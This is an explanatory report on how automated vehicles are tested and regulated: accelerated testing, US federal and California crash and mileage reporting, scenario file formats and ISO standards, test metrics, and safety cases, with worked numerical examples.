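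### Making rare crashes common in simulation

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need methods besides driving, and listed accelerated testing among them. In accelerated testing, a tester simulates dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for this when estimating the crash rate. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this method to lane changes, and *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) applied it to following another car. Both papers contrast the method with worst-case searches, which can find a weakness but can't show how often it would matter on the road.

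The statistical technique is importance sampling. If $f(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated chance of a crash is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is hard, and the car crashes in 2% of the hard ones and in none of the others. The true crash rate is 2 in 100,000 cut-ins. If a tester draws cut-ins as they occur in traffic, the tester needs a million runs to see about 20 crashes. If the tester makes half the runs hard, 2,000 runs are enough, which is 500 times fewer. The tester then weights each of the 20 crashes by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the estimate is $20 \times 0.002 / 2{,}000$, which is again 2 in 100,000.

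The estimate's accuracy depends on the traffic model that supplies $f$. If hard cut-ins actually make up one in 500, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the error. The tester also has to know which situations are hard. Suppose the car also crashes in one in 10,000 easy cut-ins, perhaps because of an odd reflection. The true rate is then six times the estimate, but 1,000 easy runs have about a 90% chance of including no such crash. The tests also leave out any situation that is missing from the traffic model.

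In 2023 Feng, Sun and colleagues extended the approach to longer drives in a *Nature* paper on dense reinforcement learning. Testing is harder to accelerate on long drives because a crash may depend on many decisions by several surrounding cars, and nearly all of those decisions are harmless. The researchers removed the harmless moments from the training data and used the rest to teach simulated cars when to make a dangerous move. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks with virtual traffic around it. The method cut the required driving by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

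Later in 2023 some of the same researchers published a traffic model trained to reproduce real rates of crashes and near-misses as well as ordinary speeds and gaps. This addresses the weakest part of the method, but the method still depends on people driving around a robotaxi as they did around the cars in the recordings, and on the new city resembling the old one.

### Why a good average didn't keep Waymo on California's freeways

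On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions.

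The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay in place until the company corrects the problems. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that safety problems have stopped the company's freeway rides in California twice in 2026.

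None of this contradicts the 82% figure. Waymo said that the incidents near the Highway 101 site caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't count as injury crashes. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison couldn't have shown that Waymo's cars were safe on them.

Even if such mistakes caused injuries, the average might hardly change. Suppose Waymo's cars had met 2,700 freeway closures in their 271 million miles, entered 1% of them, and injured someone in one of every nine entries. That would add three injury crashes to the 183, and the reduction would still round to 82%. People working inside the closures would face a new risk, even though the average rider's risk would barely change.

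Driverless cars can also fail together in a way that human drivers rarely do, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, such as misreading a set of cones. The usual confidence intervals treat crashes as independent events, so they can understate how quickly a fleet's record could worsen after a bad update or a move to unfamiliar roads. A regulator relying on injury rates would learn of the problem only after people had been hurt.

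## Are the safety data that companies report comparable?

Waymo's rivals don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. They must report crashes to the US government, and companies that operate in California also report to the state. These records help identify dangerous faults but are much less useful for comparing the safety of different companies' cars.

### What companies must report to the federal government

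The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems (ADSs) and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and if the crash meets one of these thresholds.

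| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow-away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the ADS vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
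| Less damage, after another vehicle struck the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

The damage threshold for ADS crashes, introduced in 2025, makes comparisons over time harder. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 minor collisions a year, and in 40 of them another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes a few hundred dollars of damage. Under the new rule, the fleet's reported count falls from 100 to 60, although its cars drive no differently.

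In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA answered fourteen public comments and kept the order as it was. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation.

### Why the federal reports can't rank companies

The crash reports don't include mileage. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California since 2021, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Texas may have fewer crashes because driverless cars have driven less there, so these counts don't show where the cars are safer. Comparing two companies' crash counts raises the same problem.

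NHTSA acknowledges that it didn't design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It uses the reports as an early warning of defects, and can ask for mileage if it opens an investigation. Not collecting mileage routinely is reasonable for that purpose, because a car that drags a pedestrian deserves an investigation however far the fleet has driven. NHTSA's other reason, that collecting mileage would create extra work for companies, is weaker. It expects 67 companies to report ADS crashes and estimates that the whole programme takes 19,208 hours of work a year. If each of the 67 also filed a monthly mileage report that took two hours, the total would rise by 1,608 hours, or about 8%. Mileage would be harder to collect for Level 2 systems, because most of those cars belong to private owners.

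Crash counts also depend on how companies find out about crashes. A company must report a crash once it hears of it from any source, including a customer, a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data automatically will probably hear of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so its higher count could reflect better monitoring rather than worse driving. This matters less for robotaxis, whose operators usually have detailed recordings. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, raised underreporting as one of its objections in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, its response to the amended order. NHTSA checks the reports against police records, news stories and complaints, but it has declined to require independent verification, partly because that would delay the reports.

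Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. They have to justify these requests, and NHTSA can refuse them. Without the version, researchers can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update, and without the written account they may not be able to tell what the car did wrong. When commenters asked for more detail about traffic and signals, NHTSA replied that companies could put relevant information in the written account, which they can ask to withhold.

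### How equally good firms can have different disengagement rates

For years, companies testing autonomous cars in California gave the state's DMV a yearly report of the miles they drove and of each disengagement. A disengagement occurred when the autonomous mode was deactivated because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Anyone could rank the companies by miles per disengagement, but the result depended heavily on how each company instructed its drivers.

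Suppose firms A and B each test identical software on the same streets for 100,000 miles. Each firm's test drivers feel uneasy 100 times, and in two of those cases the car would have hit something.

- Firm A tells drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. It reports 100 disengagements, or one per 1,000 miles.
- Firm B tells drivers to wait until a collision looks likely. They take over 10 times, including both times when the car would have crashed, so the firm reports one disengagement per 10,000 miles.

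Firm B looks ten times better, although both firms use the same software. Firm A could then replay its 100 takeovers in simulation, conclude that only two were necessary for safety, and report one takeover per 50,000 miles, which would make it look five times better than firm B. Ranking firms this way also rewards them for telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous.

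The California DMV's definition limits disengagements to failures and safety needs, but its *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, so the DMV's own descriptions support both ways of counting. The DMV ended disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports also covered only vehicles under testing permits, which excluded robotaxis operating under a commercial permit.

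### What California collects instead

The California DMV adopted the replacement rules on 28 April 2026. They focus on events with more specific definitions, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California State Assembly paper describes which vehicles each report covers.

| Report | What a company must report | Vehicles |
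|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The same information as in the federal report | Test and commercial |
| Mileage | Distance driven | Test and commercial |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves or drives it | Test and commercial |
| System failures | A malfunction that leads a test driver to take over | Test and commercial |
| Hard braking | A loss of at least 3 m/s, with braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Test only |

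Having data on both crashes and mileage is the biggest improvement, because it should allow the California DMV to calculate a crash rate in the state for every company with a permit, including those that publish nothing voluntarily. Companies must keep filing crash reports in the same format even if the federal government abolishes its order. They did not have to start reporting mileage, immobilisations and hard braking until 120 days after the testing rules took effect, so there is little data to compare yet.

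The hard-braking reports could be particularly informative because unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions. According to a study cited by the Assembly, these made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. A company has to report the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and the closing speed. If a car braked hard while closing at 10 m/s on an object 30 m ahead, an analyst could work out that gentle braking would have been enough, provided the object kept its speed. A company can also report that the system recognised no object, which would help to identify stops made for no reason.

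Braking at 4.9 m/s² doesn't trigger a hard-braking report, even when the car brakes for a shadow. Commercial robotaxis don't have to file these reports, but the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies applying for a commercial permit to submit the hard-braking events from their previous 12 months of testing.

The definition of an immobilisation leaves more room for interpretation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. The Assembly paper notes that the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of these stops might not count under a definition that requires someone to retrieve or drive the car. Yet the reporting form lists a command from a remote assistant, who advises the car without driving it, as one way a stop can end. One company might therefore report every stop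 that ended this way and another might report none.

Firms could also disagree about what counts as a system failure. If software that is working normally pulls out in front of a lorry and the test driver takes over, one firm could call this a malfunction and another a bad decision by a working system. The new rule should remove many routine takeovers from the count, but it may also remove some of the most worrying ones.

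Company reports still lack some information on location and software version. The California DMV requires coordinates precise to about 11 m for hard braking and immobilisations, but the mileage reports for test fleets give only each vehicle's total under each type of permit. An analyst could therefore count a company's hard stops on freeways but not the miles it drove on them. Companies don't have to give the software version in their monthly reports of hard braking and immobilisations, although the department can request it when it investigates an incident. Companies can also redact trade secrets from the public copies.

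### What companies publish voluntarily, and what they keep back

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, crash rates by city and type of crash, and the human benchmark it uses, but no separate figures for each software version.

Tesla's disclosures have been harder to use. Its quarterly safety reports, published from 2018, gave average miles per crash with and without Autopilot, its Level 2 system, but not the underlying crash counts or total mileage. The Autopilot figures counted crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed and Autopilot had been on within five seconds of impact. A crash ten seconds after Autopilot switched off could therefore appear in NHTSA's data, which use a 30-second limit, but not in Tesla's Autopilot figures. Those figures are also not directly comparable with Waymo's, because they cover supervised driving, much of it on motorways, rather than driverless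 taxi trips in cities.

The people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that crash recordings would reveal how their cars work. That is an understandable reason to withhold a video or parts of a written account, but a much weaker reason to withhold monthly mileage, though mileage can show competitors how quickly a company is expanding. Companies also complain about the work of reporting. In California, they argued that disengagement reporting produced too many reports of routine events unrelated to safety.

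Voluntary figures probably also make the industry look safer than it is, because a company with a poor crash rate has less reason to publish it. Waymo's results are therefore weak evidence about companies that publish nothing.

### Could UN reporting supply a common rate?

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 include in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting safety data after a system is deployed. Draft guidance from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences", a type of safety event that manufacturers report. If authorities in different countries applied the same thresholds, they would count the same kinds of events in the numerator when calculating occurrence rates.

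Companies' safety data aren't guaranteed to be comparable. UNECE's guidance doesn't create new obligations, and a later version, the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, was due for further changes before a September 2026 meeting. China's representative told the UN working group that the country's regulation would add more detailed provisions.

A common threshold also doesn't determine whether occurrences should be counted per hour or per kilometre. Suppose a shuttle averages 15 km/h, a motorway car averages 120 km/h, and each has one critical occurrence per 10,000 hours. Their hourly rates are the same, but the shuttle has one occurrence per 150,000 km and the car one per 1.2 million km, so the shuttle's rate per kilometre is eight times higher. Regulators would have to choose one unit, or preferably collect both, and compare vehicles with similar ODDs.

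### What a minimum public dataset would need

Marsh (2026), in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, asked for standard definitions, categories and metrics in the federal order. Marsh, who runs the company Robo Shepherd, objects that "crash" covers many events that manufacturers can't influence. NHTSA kept the broad definition so that companies don't have to make subjective decisions about what to report. That seems the better choice for a public dataset, because analysts can later leave out crashes in which another driver struck a stationary robotaxi, but they can't recover crashes that a company decided not to report.

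A useful minimum would be each company's monthly mileage and its crashes above a common threshold, both broken down by city, road type, software version and whether a human was supervising. Companies could label software versions with codes, such as A and B, so that researchers could group crashes by version without learning anything about the product. Most of the resulting categories would be very small. At Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a category with 50,000 miles would usually contain none. But researchers can add small categories together, and they can't separate city streets from freeways if a company reports only a total.

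Regulators would also need to check the dataset. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle knocked the person into its path. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the incident before the part showing the dragging. Under the federal order, late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. These penalties give companies a reason to report honestly, but regulators still need police reports or access to the original recordings to find out what a company left out.

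NHTSA may get another chance to collect comparable data. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists a planned rule on assessing ADS performance, for which NHTSA would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". NHTSA plans to ask for public comments first, so companies don't yet have to report these metrics.

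## How far have scenario descriptions and test metrics been standardised?

Standards bodies agree much more on how to describe a test than on what counts as passing it. They have published file formats for roads and traffic, five ISO documents on test scenarios, and definitions of driving metrics. NHTSA could build on this work if it writes a rule on metrics.

### File formats for roads, traffic and operating conditions

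The most widely shared formats come from ASAM, the industry association that maintains OpenDRIVE. Each one describes a different part of a test.

| Format | What it describes | Example for a cut-in | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDRIVE | Roads, lanes, markings and signals | A straight motorway with two lanes in each direction | 1.9.0, May 2026 |
| OpenSCENARIO XML | Precise traffic behaviour | The other car moves over when the gap falls below 30 m | 1.4.0, May 2026 |
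| OpenSCENARIO DSL | Traffic behaviour with ranges, checks and coverage goals | Any slower car moves over 5 to 80 m ahead | 2.2.0, March 2026 |
| OpenODD | The conditions for which a system is designed | Motorways, up to 130 km/h, no snow | 1.0.0, April 2025 |
| Open Simulation Interface (OSI) | Data that parts of a simulation exchange as it runs | The position of each car at each step | Newer than 3.7.0 of July 2024 |

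An OpenDRIVE file attaches lanes, slopes and signs to a reference line along each road. ASAM intends developers to exchange these files between simulators so that they don't have to rebuild the same junction for each one.

OpenODD turns the limits of a system into rules that software can read. ASAM lets developers write the rules in a spreadsheet, for example, and translate them into other formats. A program could then check a scenario against the rules and drop it if it involves snow and the rules exclude snow. This would make it easier to choose common tests for vehicles with similar operational design domains (ODDs).

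OSI works while the simulation is running. During a cut-in, the simulator can send a "GroundTruth" message with the exact positions of both cars, and a sensor model uses these to calculate what a radar would detect. A "TrafficCommand" message tells the other car to change lanes, and a "TrafficUpdate" message returns its new state. ASAM designed these messages so that developers could connect any sensor to any simulator and any driving function.

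### A cut-in as a file

An OpenSCENARIO XML file consists of actions and the triggers that start them. The simplified fragment below describes the cut-in from earlier sections, in which the ego vehicle drives at 90 km/h and the other car at 54 km/h. The lines between arrows are comments.

```xml
<Event name="CutIn">
  <Action name="MoveOver">
    <LaneChangeAction>
      <!-- take 3 s, along a smooth S-shaped path -->
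      <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="sinusoidal"
          dynamicsDimension="time" value="3"/>
      <!-- finish in the ego vehicle's lane -->
      <LaneChangeTarget>
        <RelativeTargetLane entityRef="Ego" value="0"/>
      </LaneChangeTarget>
    </LaneChangeAction>
  </Action>
  <StartTrigger>
    <!-- start when the bumper-to-bumper gap drops below 30 m -->
    <Condition name="GapBelow30" conditionEdge="rising" delay="0">
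      <RelativeDistanceCondition entityRef="Ego"
          relativeDistanceType="longitudinal" freespace="true"
          rule="lessThan" value="30"/>
    </Condition>
  </StartTrigger>
</Event>
```

The complete file is much longer, because it also has to create the vehicles, set their starting speeds and name the road file.

The extra detail removes ambiguities. "A gap of 30 m at the cut-in" could mean 30 m when the other car starts to move sideways or when it crosses the lane line. In this file it means the start of the movement. The car's centre crosses the line 1.5 s later, when an ego vehicle that hasn't braked is only 15 m behind. Without the "freespace" setting, the 30 m would be measured between fixed reference points on the two cars, and the real gap would be about a car's length shorter.

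OpenSCENARIO DSL, a programming language for scenarios, describes what should happen without fixing every number. A simplified version of the same cut-in might look like this:

```
other_car.drive() with:
    speed([10kph..50kph], slower_than: ego)
    lane(side_of: ego, side: right, at: start)
    lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
    position([5m..80m], ahead_of: ego, at: end)
```

A tool can generate an unlimited number of concrete cut-ins from these lines. According to ASAM, the language also supports checks and coverage metrics, so one file can include the pass rule and a goal such as testing gap distances in every 5 m band. But two tools can generate different speeds and gaps from the same file, so laboratories that want to repeat each other's tests have to publish the values they used.

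In 2021 ASAM planned its scenario language as version 2.0 of the existing OpenSCENARIO standard. Engel (2021) promised full compatibility in *Implementers Forum ASAM OpenSCENARIO V2.0*, saying that converted scenarios would behave the same when run. ASAM now maintains the XML format and the language as separate standards, and encourages but does not require their developers to keep them aligned. A company with thousands of XML scenarios therefore can't count on converting them without changing some tests.

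Commercial software doesn't always support the latest versions either. MathWorks' Driving Scenario Designer exports only versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the XML format, from 2020 and 2021, according to MathWorks' *Export Driving Scenario to ASAM OpenSCENARIO XML File*, so it can't export the lane layers that ASAM added in May 2026 to describe roadworks, which caused problems for Waymo's cars on freeways. Some researchers also maintain their own formats. WISE Lab's *GeoScenario2*, for example, describes a scenario language built on OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world.

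### The ISO 34501 to 34505 series

ASAM's formats are for software, while the ISO series covers the process people follow when testing. ISO has published first editions of all five parts.

| Standard | Published | Subject | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 34501 | October 2022 | Vocabulary | Level 3 and above |
| ISO 34502 | November 2022 | A framework for evaluating safety with scenarios | Limited-access highways only; excludes misuse, human-machine interfaces and cybersecurity |
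| ISO 34503 | August 2023 | A taxonomy and definition format for ODDs | Excludes test procedures and monitoring of ODD conditions |
| ISO 34504 | February 2024 | Sorting scenarios into categories | Levels 3 to 5 |
| ISO 34505 | June 2025 | Evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases | Level 3 and above, mainly for safety tests |

ISO's (2022) vocabulary is useful because companies often use words such as "scenario" and "test case" interchangeably. The framework in ISO 34502 is narrower, covering only controlled-access highways and not the city streets where robotaxis do most of their driving.

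ISO (2023) provides categories for describing an ODD, and OpenODD gives developers a way to write these descriptions as files. ISO (2024) uses tags to describe scenarios. The cut-in above could be tagged "motorway", "cut-in" and "dry road", and a tester could search for every scenario with all three tags. This works across several databases only if their owners apply the tags in the same way. If one owner counts any lane change up to 80 m ahead as a cut-in and another counts only those up to 30 m ahead, the same search will return easier tests from the first owner's database.

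ISO 34505 comes closest to describing a whole test. It defines a test case as the inputs, steps, test platforms and expected results, including pass/fail criteria, developed for a particular objective (ISO, 2025). Testers first choose and rank scenarios and turn them into test cases. They then monitor each run and compare the results with the specification. They also examine whether a simulation was valid and how often the situation occurs in real traffic. Most of the standard's other clauses set requirements, but it gives only recommendations on coverage, which fits the lack of an agreed coverage measure.

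ISO describes ISO 34505 as a methodology and procedure for producing test cases, so two companies could follow it carefully and still end up with different scenarios and pass marks. An auditor could still compare how they made their choices, which is hard when each company invents its own process.

### Projects that built scenario methods and databases

Several publicly supported projects have tried to supply the scenarios themselves. They differ a lot in where their scenarios come from and who can use them.

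| Project | Focus | Source of scenarios | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, Germany, 2016–2019 | Level 3 driving on motorways | Recorded drives, accident data, simulator studies, experts | Public methods; database built for partners | A process leading from recorded traffic to a test verdict |
| VVM, Germany, 2019–2023 | Levels 4 and 5 in cities, especially at junctions | Expert analysis and recorded traffic | Public methods | A way to connect test evidence to a safety argument |
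| SAKURA, Japan, from 2018 | Motorways at first | Recorded Japanese traffic | Public methods; database built for Japanese industry | The approach behind much of ISO 34502 |
| Safety Pool, Britain | Many different ODDs | Expert knowledge, data, and users' submissions | Credits for contributing scenarios | Over 250,000 scenarios |
| SUNRISE, EU, 2022–2025 | Connected and automated vehicles | Other organisations' databases | One platform that links to them | A common assessment method and search system |

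In the PEGASUS project, German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked together on how to test self-driving cars on motorways. Their process for cut-ins was to find every cut-in in a set of recordings, measure the speeds and gaps, and use the results to set parameter ranges for tests. Engineers then ran most of the tests in simulation and checked some on a track. The later VVM project covered city junctions, where many more road users can interact and recorded examples of any one situation are scarcer.

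SAKURA addressed how extreme a test should be, which PEGASUS's parameter ranges leave open. Under its approach, an automated car must avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If recordings showed that 99% of cut-ins leave a gap of at least 8 m, for example, a regulator could treat shorter gaps as too rare to foresee, then exclude any remaining cases in which a competent, careful human driver couldn't avoid a collision. The principle is sensible, but the resulting limits depend on the percentage chosen, the traffic recorded and the skill assumed of the human driver. Japanese and German recordings could give different limits.

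Safety Pool is by far the largest database by its own count of 250,000 scenarios, but that number is hard to interpret. An earlier example had 9.8 million variants of a single cut-in, 39 times as many. Japan's carmakers use a framework with 24 basic types of conflict between vehicles on motorways. Each type stands for an unlimited number of concrete scenarios, so the two counts can't be used to compare how many situations Safety Pool and the framework cover.

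The University of Warwick's WMG and the company Deepen AI created Safety Pool, a scenario database for automated vehicles. Over 450 organisations had enrolled by its public launch, according to Innovation News Network's *World’s largest scenario database for automated vehicles opens to public*. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that users earn credits by submitting scenarios, which Safety Pool scores on validity and on how much they differ from other scenarios, and exchange the credits for access to more. *Translating Crowdsourced Scenarios for use in Simulation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes *Safety Pool Studio*, which lets members of the public contribute scenarios by placing road users on tiles that represent pieces of road.

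The credits give secretive companies a reason to share scenarios, which few other schemes do. Rewarding unusual scenarios helps developers find failures, but it makes the database a poor sample of ordinary traffic. Companies with different credits may also test on different scenarios, and a contributor already knows the scenarios it submitted. To make a benchmark from the database, an organiser would have to choose a fixed set of scenarios, hide some of them and write rules for running the rest.

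SUNRISE links its framework to existing databases instead of building another large library, which avoids duplication, according to CCAM, the European partnership for automated mobility. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a system that lets a tester search the connected databases with one query and then assign the scenarios to simulation, a track or both. The project also defined a set of simulation tools with standard connections, so that a tester could replace one, such as the traffic simulator, without replacing the rest.

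*Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (Skoglund, Thorsen and colleagues, 2025) applied the SUNRISE framework to an automated truck that parks with a semi-trailer, using simulation, model-scale trucks and full-size trucks. This is evidence that the framework can guide an assessment across different test environments, at least at low speed in a confined area, but not that two independent laboratories would reach the same verdict. A later EU project, SYNERGIES, plans to use the framework, according to Connected Automated Driving's *An interactive tool for CCAM safety validation*, and could test whether laboratories agree.

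### Metrics without pass marks

In 2023 Singh and colleagues wrote that no vehicle safety metric or set of metrics was accepted across the community. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the industry's levels of driving automation, has since published a recommended set in *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), also called J3237. For each metric, the document gives a definition, characteristics, guidance on its use, and any evidence from earlier research linking it to safety outcomes.

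SAE leaves the assumptions, parameters and thresholds for J3237's metrics to whoever applies them, and expects that regulators, industry or researchers may set values later. J3237 also doesn't cover how to apply the metrics in practice, because different systems may need different metrics. *DDT Performance Assessment of an OEM AV* (Wishart, 2024) describes an assessment of a May Mobility vehicle that used J3237's metrics along with a separate methodology for interpreting several measurements together.

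No single threshold for time to collision (TTC) suits every situation. A TTC of 1 s is normal for a car parking at 5 km/h, 1.4 m from a garage wall, but on a motorway it usually means that something has gone badly wrong. Without shared thresholds, however, published results are easy to misread. Suppose two companies each record 1,000 cut-ins, and in both sets the lowest TTC is below 3 s in 90 cases and below 1.5 s in 12 of those. If one company uses a 3 s threshold and the other uses 1.5 s, the first reports 90 critical events and the second reports 12, although their cars drove equally well.

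Companies could largely avoid this problem by publishing the lowest TTC from every run. A reader could then apply any threshold to both sets of results. The companies would have to agree on how to calculate TTC, which a metrics standard can specify, but not on which values are acceptable.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE, recommended safety metrics for manufacturers deciding whether to deploy fleets of driverless taxis or delivery vehicles (AVSC, 2021). In a later document on thresholds, it proposed comparing automated driving with observed human driving (AVSC, 2023). According to EV Design & Manufacturing, the 2023 document sets out a process for deriving targets and works through an example for one use case.

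Basing a threshold on human driving gives developers a way to justify it, but they still have to decide which drivers to copy. Many people follow too closely on motorways, so a minimum gap that 95% of drivers keep might be unsafe, while half of drivers would fail a minimum set at the human median. Two developers could also arrive at different thresholds because they started with recordings from different cities.

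Neither J3237 nor the AVSC's process sets a common pass mark for the industry. IEEE 2846, the standard on safety models, does not fix its values either. Some laws set numerical limits, as the EU's cut-in rule does, but each limit applies only to the situations and vehicles that the law covers.

### What two laboratories can do differently with the same file

ASAM (2024) calls it "common understanding" that different simulators won't necessarily give the same results, so two laboratories that run the same scenario file may not get comparable results. ASAM's *Introduction* to the XML format lists what the format leaves out, including test verdicts, advanced vehicle dynamics and detailed driver models. A file can specify rain, for example, but its effects depend on the simulator.

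If laboratories A and B both run the 30 m cut-in, they could make all of the choices below without changing the file. The braking figures are for steady braking from the moment the other car starts to move over.

| Left open | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 0.01 s | 0.15 s | In B the cut-in can start up to 1.5 m late, with a TTC of 2.85 s instead of 3 s |
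| Driver model | The other car holds its speed | It accelerates at 1 m/s² | The ego vehicle must brake at 1.7 m/s² in A but only 0.7 m/s² in B |
| Tolerances on a test track | Repeats any run that misses the specified values | Accepts a 28 m gap and a speed of 52 km/h | The ego vehicle must brake at 2.0 m/s² in B |
| Weather model | Rain affects only the tyres | Rain also blurs the camera images | The ego vehicle may detect the other car later in B |
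| Oracle | No contact | TTC must stay above 1.5 s | A run with a lowest TTC of 1.2 s passes in A and fails in B |

Triggers can cause a larger difference because they depend on the ego vehicle's own behaviour. ASAM's *Conditions and triggers* warns that the same set of actions can lead to many different outcomes. Suppose the other car is set to cut in when the gap drops below 30 m. If a cautious ego vehicle slows to match the other car's speed at 35 m, the other car never moves over. A tester who checks only for collisions would record a pass even though no cut-in took place.

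A time-based trigger guarantees that the cut-in happens, but the cut-in can be harder for some vehicles than for others. Suppose the cars start 60 m apart and the other car, travelling at 15 m/s, moves over after 3 s. An ego vehicle at 25 m/s then has a 30 m gap and a time to collision (TTC) of 3 s, while one at 27 m/s has a 24 m gap and a TTC of 2 s. This may be fair, since the faster vehicle's own speed contributed to the difficulty, but a report that gives only "pass" or "fail" won't show that the two vehicles faced different tests.

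Much of this is easy to fix. Organisers can specify the time step and require the same traffic model in every simulator. OpenSCENARIO DSL can include the pass rule, and ISO 34505's comparison of planned and actual runs would show when a planned cut-in did not happen. Laboratories would also have to agree on how far a run may depart from the plan before they discard it.

A VNN-COMP problem needs only two files and a time limit. An equivalent driving test would need the road and scenario files, the traffic model, the time step, the tolerances, the oracle, and a record of the speeds and gaps that each vehicle actually encountered. The organisers would also need a reference simulator or track results, because simulators that qualify under ISO/PAS 34506 can still produce different results.

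## What do regulators require in place of a common test?

Most regulators ask the manufacturer for a safety case instead of setting one compulsory driving test with fixed pass marks, and some add numerical limits for particular situations such as cut-ins. A compulsory test could settle disagreements between laboratories, which can differ over whether a car passed even when they use the same scenario file.

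### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims about a vehicle, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose a company wants approval for a city shuttle that travels at up to 30 km/h. One branch of its safety case might cover pedestrians:

- Main claim: the shuttle stops for any pedestrian who steps into its path at least 15 m ahead.
  - Detection claim: the shuttle detects the pedestrian within 0.5 s. Evidence: 20,000 recorded encounters, of which two took longer.
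  - Planning claim: the planner orders full braking whenever its object list has a pedestrian in the path. Evidence: a formal proof about the planning code.
  - Braking claim: the shuttle brakes at 5 m/s² or harder. Evidence: 200 stops on a test track.
  - Argument: at 30 km/h the shuttle covers 4.2 m in 0.5 s and then needs 6.9 m to stop. That makes 11.1 m, which is less than 15 m.

A reviewer can now look for gaps. If the test track was dry and wet leaves halve the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the shuttle needs 18.1 m to stop and hits the pedestrian. The company could limit the shuttle to 27 km/h in wet conditions, which shortens the stopping distance to 15 m, or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain (ODD). It also has to argue that two slow detections in 20,000 are acceptable, which testing cannot establish.

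The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes that developers submit a safety case report to the regulator. This safety case would describe the vehicles and their operation, and include safety analyses, test results and evidence of how the developer manages safety. It would also have to explain why all this is enough. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, similarly calls evidence without a claim "simply trivia" in describing its own safety case.

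### What the standards add

Several standards help companies decide what a safety case should cover. Each deals with a different source of danger or part of the work.

| Standard | What it adds | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | A camera cable comes loose |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken, including foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
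| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | The safety of machine-learned components, including their training data | The training images contain hardly any wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 (first published in 2020) | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, with long lists of topics to consider | Nobody on board can respond when a passenger collapses |
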